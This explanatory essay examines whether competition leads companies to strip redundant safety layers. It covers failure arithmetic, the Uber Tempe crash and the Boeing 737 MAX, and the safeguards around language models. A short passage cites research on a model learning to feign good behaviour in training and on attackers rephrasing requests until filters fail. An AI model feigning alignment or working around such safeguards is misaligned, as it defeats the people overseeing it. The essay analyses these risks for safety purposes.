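# Competitive pressure to strip safety redundancy from deployed AI systems

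## Safety redundancy and how to tell whether competition removed it

Safety redundancy means having more than one layer able to prevent or limit the same harm, so that one failure is not enough to cause it. Aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and cars that drive themselves for all or part of a journey depend on it. Developers of large AI models have also adopted the idea, usually calling it "defence in depth". But every layer adds expense or delay, so a company that expects a rival to reach the market first has a reason to leave one out. People disagree about how often companies do this and how much danger results.

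### The layers in a car

A car with driving software may carry several cameras and a radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in the dark. Some cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combines the readings into one picture of the surroundings (sensor fusion) and uses it to steer and brake. Many cars also have a separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. The last layer is a human monitor. Driver assistance requires a human to supervise at all times, but an automated driving system does the whole driving task, so the human layer remains only if the company keeps a test driver in the seat.

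If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian crossing an unlit road, its radar may still detect her. If the driving software discards the radar reading, the automatic emergency braking may still stop the car, and if it doesn't activate, the human may still brake. Testing is also a safety layer, even though it isn't hardware, because a month on a closed track can expose a fault before it endangers the public.

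A second camera and a radar both add redundancy to a first camera, but they protect against different failures. The second camera helps if the first one breaks, but very little if low sun or fog blinds both. Engineers call a single event that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge aircraft, gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for the system to handle and shut down, passing control to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

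The usual remedy for safety layers failing together is diversity. Its strongest form uses different physical inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. A car's camera and radar also use different inputs. But diverse layers can still fail together. Designers who share assumptions about normal conditions tend to build layers that all struggle in the same abnormal conditions, and snow on the front of a car can cover two different sensors.

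### The arithmetic

If two safety layers each miss one hazard in 100, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely (the misses are independent), the chance that both miss a hazard is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Removing one layer would make missed hazards a hundred times as common.

Real layers seldom behave so well. A standard correction, the beta-factor model, appears in a risk handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It splits a component's failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a part with a common cause, β*Q*, which takes down every component in the group. Two layers then miss the same hazard either because each fails for its own reasons or because one cause defeats both:

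P(both miss) = ((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*

If *Q* is 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared, this gives a miss rate of 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Shared failures account for over nine-tenths of that rate. Removing a layer still raises the miss rate to 1 in 100, but this is about nine times as many misses, compared with a hundred times as many if the layers failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both layers miss | Misses after removing one layer |
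|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as common |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 | 17 times as common |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 9 times as common |
| 20% | 1 in 484 | 5 times as common |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | no change |

A tenth is a realistic share for industrial equipment, though perhaps a little low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) examined about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and estimated that 11% to 20% of failures were shared, depending on the type of equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. These estimates are for groups of similar components, such as valves or gas detectors. A camera and a radar ought to share fewer failures than two valves of the same make, but this needs to be measured.

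The formula is crude. It assumes that a common cause defeats either every layer in the group or none, which is why the NRC handbook recommends it mainly where data are limited, and the version above gives both layers the same miss rate. Still, it shows that the more failures two layers share, the less protection is lost by removing one. A carmaker that says its radar added little to its cameras is therefore claiming either that the two sensors missed mostly the same hazards or that the radar was poor to begin with. Test data could check both explanations.

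### What a layer costs

Sensors add to the cost of every car, and calibrating them, writing their software and testing the result takes engineers months that a competitor may not be spending. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that a redundant component adds cost even if it costs less than developing the original did. They also find that it generally lowers the chance of system failure, but by less than managers expect when they assume that components fail independently.

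A less obvious drawback of redundancy is that it adds complexity. When two layers disagree, something has to decide which one to trust, and that arbiter can fail too. Making the arbiter redundant would require another arbiter above it, so, as Downer observes, designers generally end up with a single component that has to work. In a car, that component is the fusion software. Downer describes a Boeing 777 that pitched upwards without command after leaving Perth in 2005. A faulty accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed unit would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted.

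Redundant sensors can also cause more false alarms. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly reports an obstacle once in 1,000 hours of driving, and either one can trigger the brakes. If the errors are independent, the car brakes for nothing almost twice in 1,000 hours, which is nearly the sum of the two rates. Drivers call this phantom braking. It can cause a rear-end collision, and it gives drivers a reason to turn the system off.

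The software could instead require both sensors to agree, which would cut false alarms to about one in a million hours. But the car would then miss a hazard whenever *either* sensor missed it, which happens about once in 50 hazards, twice as often as with one sensor alone. So a car with two sensors can miss more hazards than a car with one, depending on a rule in its software. Without knowing that rule, we can tell little about a car's protection from its number of sensors, which matters for both Uber's braking design and Tesla's removal of radar.

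### When extra layers make things worse

Some writers go further and argue that added redundancy can reduce safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case for this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when experts were urging US nuclear facilities to hire more guards after the September 2001 attacks. Sagan worried that hiring more guards might make the facilities less secure. Any new guard could be an accomplice of the attackers, and one accomplice may be enough to defeat the whole force. Guards may also slacken when they know colleagues are on duty, which Sagan called social shirking, and an organisation that feels better protected may start to take more risks.

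Downer illustrates the technical side with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster, whether from an explosion or from losing every engine, is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines make total loss of power very unlikely, but they raise the chance of an explosion. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different numbers, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

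The argument depends on the explosions. Without them, the four-engine aircraft would crash once in 10,000 flights and the two-engine aircraft once in 100. The argument therefore holds when a layer's failure can cause harm as well as remove its protection, and when the existing layers already make total failure rare. A radar that can slam on the brakes by mistake is a little like the exploding engine, while one that just stops working leaves the cameras unaffected.

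Shirking and overconfidence can arise in cars because people are involved. By Downer's account, watching a stable system for a very rare failure requires an unrealistic tolerance for boredom. It also gives the watcher no practice at stepping in. Designers are prone to a similar error. Before volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982, the industry thought such an event so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

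The strength of these effects is uncertain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. The force as a whole is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and completely ineffective with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged.

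Later work has mostly narrowed Sagan's claim. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that infiltration could cause security to fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overconfidence did not cause such a reversal on its own, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought that Sagan's article had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

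A company that removes a sensor can fairly cite Sagan and Downer if it can show that the sensor was causing accidents, or that people were relying on it and paying less attention. The general point that redundancy sometimes backfires is weak support for removing a particular sensor. Removing it also may not restore people's attention, since a driver who learned to relax in a car with radar may keep relaxing in a car without it.

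### The layers around a language model

A company that offers a language model to the public can put several safeguards between the model and the harm somebody might do with it:

- testing before release, in which staff or outsiders try to draw out dangerous behaviour
- refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests
- filters, often smaller models, that screen what users type and what the model answers
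- monitoring of accounts and conversations after release
- restricted access, for instance keeping the most capable version for vetted customers
- for models that act on a computer, limits on what they can reach and a human who approves risky steps.

An AI system's safety layers resemble a car's in some ways. A user who gets past the refusal training may still be stopped by a filter, and an overcautious filter that blocks a harmless chemistry question is like phantom braking. The comparison is less useful for estimating how often all the layers fail together, because failures of an AI system's layers are seldom independent.

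*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses numbers to show how redundancy depends on safety techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, and nine of them add nothing. The paper then checks which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven safety techniques. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into present methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, including the case where a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.

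The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses carry a high "safety tax", meaning added expense or reduced performance. Dung and Mai predict from theory that private laboratories will avoid these techniques for fear of falling behind. Their analysis excludes monitoring and testing, the layers most like a backup sensor.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on a related task, picking the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The votes of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry roughly as much evidence as the votes of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation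 among these three models was 0.56, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Using a different supplier may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as models from one company. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised decision models repeated many of the language models' mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did roughly double the independent evidence on one test by mixing strong models with smaller, weaker ones. All of these findings concern models that grade answers, and filters that block dangerous requests may share fewer errors or more.

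Unlike a car's camera and radar, which have to cope with hazards such as fog, an AI system's safeguards also face people who want a forbidden answer and will try thousands of phrasings until one gets past all of them. Bunn makes the same distinction between guarding against accidents and guarding against intelligent opponents, who may think of something the designers did not. A miss rate of 1 in 100 measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. The removal of a safeguard is also harder to see in an AI system. Anyone can look under a car's bumper for a radar, but a company can loosen a filter on its own servers overnight without any outward sign.

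### Three questions and four rival explanations

To say that competition stripped a layer from a product is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was a layer removed?
2. Did its removal raise risk?
3. Was competition the reason?

A company can remove safety redundancy by taking out a physical part, switching off a layer in software, raising the threshold at which a layer acts, or shortening the testing before launch. Never fitting a layer is different, because there is no earlier version of the product with that layer to compare against. Replacing a layer is also different, because if new software does the old sensor's job equally well, the protection may be the same even though the number of layers has changed.

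It is harder to establish whether removing a layer increased risk. The possibilities in the table above range from no change to a hundredfold rise in missed hazards, not counting any false alarms that disappear along with the layer. A missed hazard also leads to a crash only if the remaining layers, including the human, fail. Crashes are rare and products change constantly, so a fleet that drops its radar and improves its camera software in the same year may show no rise in crashes, even if keeping the radar would have saved lives. It is more useful to compare the product as sold with the same product with the layer still in place.

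Most accusations that competition removed a safety layer are weakest on motive, because companies remove layers for many reasons. Cost-cutting is the most common, and even a firm with no rivals does it to raise profit, though the two explanations overlap when price competition drives the cost-cutting. A parts shortage can also force a manufacturer to remove a layer. If that is the whole explanation, the layer should go when supply runs out and return when supply recovers. Sometimes a large customer demands the change, perhaps because it wants a product its staff can use without retraining, or a model with fewer refusals. The engineers may also sincerely believe that the layer does not help. If so, the company should have test results from before the decision, and should have made the same choice without rivals. Sincere belief is the hardest of these reasons to separate from competition, because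 people under pressure to ship find it easier to believe that a slow or expensive layer was useless.

Competition caused the removal of a safety layer if the company would have kept the layer had its rivals been slower or fewer. Good evidence would include internal messages that tie the removal to a rival's launch date, a layer that comes back once the pressure eases, or similar firms that cut more where they face more competitors. A missing sensor in a crowded market is not enough to show that competition was the cause.

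Several kinds of evidence can help show whether competition led a company to remove a safety layer. Accident investigators who can demand documents and interview staff can often establish which layers a company had switched off and who made the decision, but a single crash doesn't show how often this happens. Regulators' files cover whole fleets and record when changes were made, but the reasons in them are mostly the ones the company chose to give. Comparing carmakers helps with motive, because if firms in the same market make opposite choices about sensors, competition alone cannot explain either choice.

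Mathematical models of race dynamics, the way rivals' expected moves change how much each competitor spends on safety, can show when racing would lead companies to skimp, but not whether any company has. Experiments and statistical studies come closest to isolating the effect of competition, but usually in settings not closely related to cars or AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety policies that list the safeguards they will require as their models grow more capable and any exceptions they have reserved in case a rival moves first. To find out whether a company has used such an exception, readers can check its system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's testing and safeguards, and compare one release with the next.

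## Accident investigations of the Uber crash in Tempe and the Boeing 737 MAX

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's record of what it detected and on video of the person in the driver's seat.

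The car was a Volvo XC90. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted it with an automated driving system that was still under development. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, while an operator in the driver's seat watched the road and was supposed to take over in an emergency. Compared with Uber's earlier test cars, or with the Volvo as sold, the car had less protection in five ways:

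- It had one lidar, where Uber's earlier Ford test cars had seven.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.
- In an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator.
- The software would not brake hard merely to soften a crash that it could no longer prevent.
- One operator rode in the car, where there had been two.

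### The last six seconds

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
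| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", and the software soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
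| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly for a right turn further along its route, not in response to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software failed to detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road because it discarded its record of her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It treated unknown objects as stationary and vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and the operators told investigators that they encountered them.

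The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and about six seconds before the impact she looked down again for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, enough to prevent the crash. It therefore named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

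### Which missing layers mattered

Reuters' *After fatal crash, Uber's use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions* (2018) reported that Uber decided in 2016 to retire its Ford Fusions, which carried seven lidars, seven radars and 20 cameras. The Volvos that replaced them had a single lidar on the roof and, by the NTSB's count, eight radars and 11 cameras. Velodyne, which made the lidar, told Reuters that a single roof unit leaves a blind zone of about three metres around the car, and that a car needs side lidars to avoid pedestrians, especially at night.

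That blind zone does not explain the crash. Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, and a car travelling at 40 mph crosses three metres in about a sixth of a second. More lidars might have given the software a steadier picture and fewer changes of label, but some evidence suggests that it did not need them. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, on software it had revised after the crash, so the result does not fairly measure how the new software would handle a surprise. It does suggest that one lidar had collected enough information.

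The missing lidars may still have made the cars more dangerous in other situations. A former employee told Reuters that during a test in late 2016, a Volvo failed to detect the lowered tailgate lift of a delivery truck and nearly hit it at 35 mph. The car in the Tempe crash had 12 ultrasonic sensors and four short-range cameras for detecting nearby objects, but according to the NTSB, neither set was in use at the time.

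The evidence that Volvo's emergency braking mattered is much stronger. The car's factory-installed system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake by itself. Volvo simulated how it would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulations, the system detected her at 50 metres, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

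Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at the very top of the pedestrian function's speed range, which ended at 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, reached a similar conclusion after driving a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed track, at the speed of the crash, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy and raised the risk of testing on public roads.

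Uber's own software was a poor substitute. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then waited one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to act. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

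The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered more than the one-second delay, which drew much of the attention after the crash. Braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking Uber allowed, and it had 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation from the speeds in the table puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg at that point. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph if it had braked from the same point. Volvo's system, which braked a fifth of a second earlier and had no such limits, would probably have made a much larger difference than removing the delay alone.

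**The second operator.** Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's self-driving cars. One sat ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting anything unusual. That September and October, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to one person.

The NTSB found that Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars reduced safety redundancy. A second person could spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to do her job. The remaining operator had more to do and now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It is impossible to know whether a second person would have prevented the crash, and that person would have spent part of the time typing on a laptop instead of watching the road. Scott Sagan's argument about shirking applies too, since two people may each leave the watching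 to the other. But it is hard to believe that the operator would have watched television for most of a shift with a colleague beside her.

Uber could have compensated by supervising its operators more closely. It had cameras pointing at them, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking Uber's ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, so it knew before Herzberg died that operators were using phones in moving test cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode.

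The changes also compounded each other, because the delay, the ban on braking to soften a crash and the loss of Volvo's system were all tolerable only if an alert human was ready to step in. Uber relied increasingly on the operator while making her job harder and leaving her to do it alone. If she was distracted, several layers of protection could fail at once, which is a common-cause failure.

### Why Uber removed them

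The NTSB report attributes the changes to technical difficulties, an operational decision and a weak safety culture, and never names competition as a cause. It mentions Waymo, the Google sister company that led the field, in a footnote about Californian test permits. Any case that competition was responsible has to rest on Uber's stated reasons, journalists' interviews and leaked emails, and that case differs for each safety layer.

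The evidence for competitive pressure is weakest in the case of Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo and Uber both told investigators that this system and Uber's self-driving system could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake unit had no way to decide which system to follow if both signaled it to brake. This is the arbiter problem Downer describes, and the NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to technical complexities.

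Uber solved both problems after the crash, though. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances. This took no more than nine months, with the whole test fleet off the road. The obstacle was real, but Uber could have removed it before testing at 45 mph at night, and a company in less of a hurry might have done so. The files contain no evidence that Uber considered this and decided against it to save time.

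Uber said it added the one-second delay because of false alarms. It reasonably feared that immature software would cause violent phantom braking. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records do not show how many followed needless braking. The NTSB thought a brief delay could be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with software that did not brake hard when a crash was certain.

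Later in 2018 Business Insider published a less flattering explanation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees of the division. Managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the division. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a product manager sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the public demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

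The sequence of events is suggestive, but the email gave safety as the reason, saying that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Others blamed confusion more than a deliberate trade-off, saying that teams did not know which features their colleagues had disabled. Safety and comfort could both have motivated the decision, because braking for shadows is dangerous and makes the ride unpleasant. Business Insider reported that tree branches had confused the car for weeks, although Uber denied that the car stopped for their shadows.

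The link to competition is also indirect, since even a division with no rivals might stage a flattering demonstration for its chief executive to protect its budget. But Uber's managers feared closure partly because people inside and outside the company thought Uber was far behind. Reuters described a company hurrying to catch up with Waymo, which had started in 2009, six years before Uber. Former employees told Reuters that management had pressed ahead to get more cars driving more miles, even as some engineers urged caution.

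The reasons for cutting the lidars are the least clear. A former employee told Reuters that Uber thought it "overdid it" with the sensors on the Fords, which could have been a sincere engineering judgement. At an event in 2016, Uber's staff pointed out how sleek the Volvo looked with one small roof mount, which is a commercial consideration. Uber declined to explain the decision. Companies ahead of Uber were using five or six lidars, so copying them would have led Uber to keep more of its own.

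The second operator is the safety layer most likely to have been removed because of competition. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car was an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road, and that the tablet had made the job simple enough for one person. Employees told Business Insider that the change let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. At the time, the industry treated miles driven without human help as the main sign of progress. Uber later admitted that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives", and some employees had bonuses tied to reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

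So Uber removed a safety layer to do more of the driving it was racing to complete. That doesn't prove competition was the cause. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and a company with no rivals would also have liked to get twice as much driving out of them. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, offered another explanation in a statement attached to the report. He thought the cars had been performing so well that managers came to believe an observer was unnecessary. He called this complacency, the same failing he saw in the operator.

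Five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, sent executives and company lawyers a long email about safety. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*). MyJoyOnline adds that he wanted Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85% and stop testing after every accident. He also complained that nobody reviewed the logs of some incidents for days or weeks, including one in which a car had driven along the pavement for several metres.

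Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents that Uber reported for an 18-month period. He may have been counting minor scrapes, or incidents in cars that people were driving by hand. He later worked for a company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had dismissed, but he sent the email before the crash, when he had nothing to gain from it. The email is good evidence that Uber's managers had received a specific warning about the missing co-driver, but weaker evidence about why the cars no longer had one. Its most telling detail is the proposal to shrink the fleet, which shows that a manager close to the testing thought Uber was running more cars than it could supervise.

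Regulators left Uber to decide which safety layers to keep. US rules did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching it off. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with an operator on board. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Under those conditions, a company can remove safety layers through carelessness, even without competitive pressure.

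### What Uber put back

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, according to the NTSB, it had made the following changes:

- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving.
- The software no longer waited before braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to soften a crash.
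- The software kept its record of an object's movements when the label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
- Two people rode in each car, and the one in the passenger seat also watched the road.
- A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Nobody spent more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.

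Uber also set up a safety department separate from its development teams. Its changes did not include more lidars.

Uber was further behind in December than it had been in March, because Waymo and General Motors had kept testing while its cars sat idle. It still restored the safety layers, because a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and two safety reviews had made going without them riskier for the company. Pennsylvania had also issued new guidance for testers, but the guidance did not call for a second operator at 25 mph, and Uber used one anyway. The return of the layers could have been a sign that competition had removed them if they had come back when the pressure eased, but the pressure had not eased.

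The restoration is better evidence about cost, because Uber ran both braking systems, dropped the delay and paid for a second person, most of which it could have done all along. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay, but its original worry may still have been justified, since the cars were now driving much more slowly with better software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case of commercial rivalry than the Uber crash, though it is harder to say that a layer of safety was removed. Two of these airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its findings in *The Design, Development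 & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Both 737 MAX crashes began with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wings stop producing enough lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When MCAS received a reading that the angle was too steep, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

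Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull it up. On the Ethiopian flight, it pushed the nose down four times in six minutes.

Boeing left the aircraft's second sensor out of MCAS, the system that most needed it. By the strict definition this did not remove a layer, because MCAS was new to the MAX and no earlier 737 had a version that compared two sensors. The effect on risk is easier to establish than in Tempe. A false reading from one sensor set off each disaster, and an MCAS that acted only when both sensors agreed would have ignored that reading. Under that rule, MCAS would also fail to act if either sensor missed a real danger. That risk would have been worth accepting, because the software was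 needed only in unusual situations and could bring down the aircraft if it acted at the wrong time. Like Downer's exploding engine, MCAS could do harm as well as fail to help.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) stated in a fact sheet that relying on one sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee replied in its main report that, if so, the rules were inadequate.

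Boeing, like Uber, counted on people to catch an automated system's mistakes while making it harder for them to do so. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, realised what was happening and told the other two to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, and the next day's crew, with thousands of hours on 737s but no third pilot, did not find the solution in time. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the committee's finding that Boeing had concealed MCAS's existence from pilots.

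The evidence of competitive pressure is more direct in the Boeing case than in the Uber files. In 2010 Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, launched the A320neo, an update of a popular airliner with engines that burned less fuel. It sold very quickly. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, a design first certified in 1967, instead of developing a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the need to compete with the A320neo put the MAX programme under intense financial pressure, which led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Airline Weekly quotes the committee's report as describing schedule pressure visible to everyone on the programme.

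The committee was also better placed than the NTSB to investigate motive. Boeing, its regulator, several airlines and others gave it roughly 600,000 pages of documents, and its staff interviewed the managers who had run the programme. But the committee was looking for someone to hold responsible, which has drawbacks. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

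Even if the committee is right about the pressure, a hurried programme does not by itself explain the choice of a single sensor. The second sensor was already installed, so Boeing saved no hardware by ignoring it. It may have saved engineering time, and perhaps extra pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt, and every new feature or warning that pilots had to learn about put that goal at risk. But the committee also blamed flawed design criteria and mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. An engineer who expected any crew to recognise and stop a false activation within seconds could have thought one sensor was enough, regardless of competition from Airbus.

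It is fair to conclude that competition shaped the MAX as a whole, including the decision to adapt an old aircraft and the push to limit training. Boeing might plausibly have connected MCAS to both sensors if Airbus had been slower, but this is unproven.

### What accident investigations miss

Investigators work backwards from a crash, so they learn a lot about the unlucky companies and almost nothing about the rest. Suppose 20 companies each drop a braking layer, and this raises each one's annual chance of a fatal crash from 1% to 5%. On average, one of the 20 will have a fatal crash that year. Investigators will write a long report about it, and the other 19 will leave no public record. A reader of the report can't tell whether 20 companies dropped the layer or only one.

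Uber's safety cuts went unnoticed outside the company until the night of the crash. Its cars had driven the same Tempe route about 50,000 times, with one operator for roughly the last five months. If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, people outside the company might never have learned that it had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. Similarly, the third pilot's intervention on the flight that landed safely in Jakarta is in the public record because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

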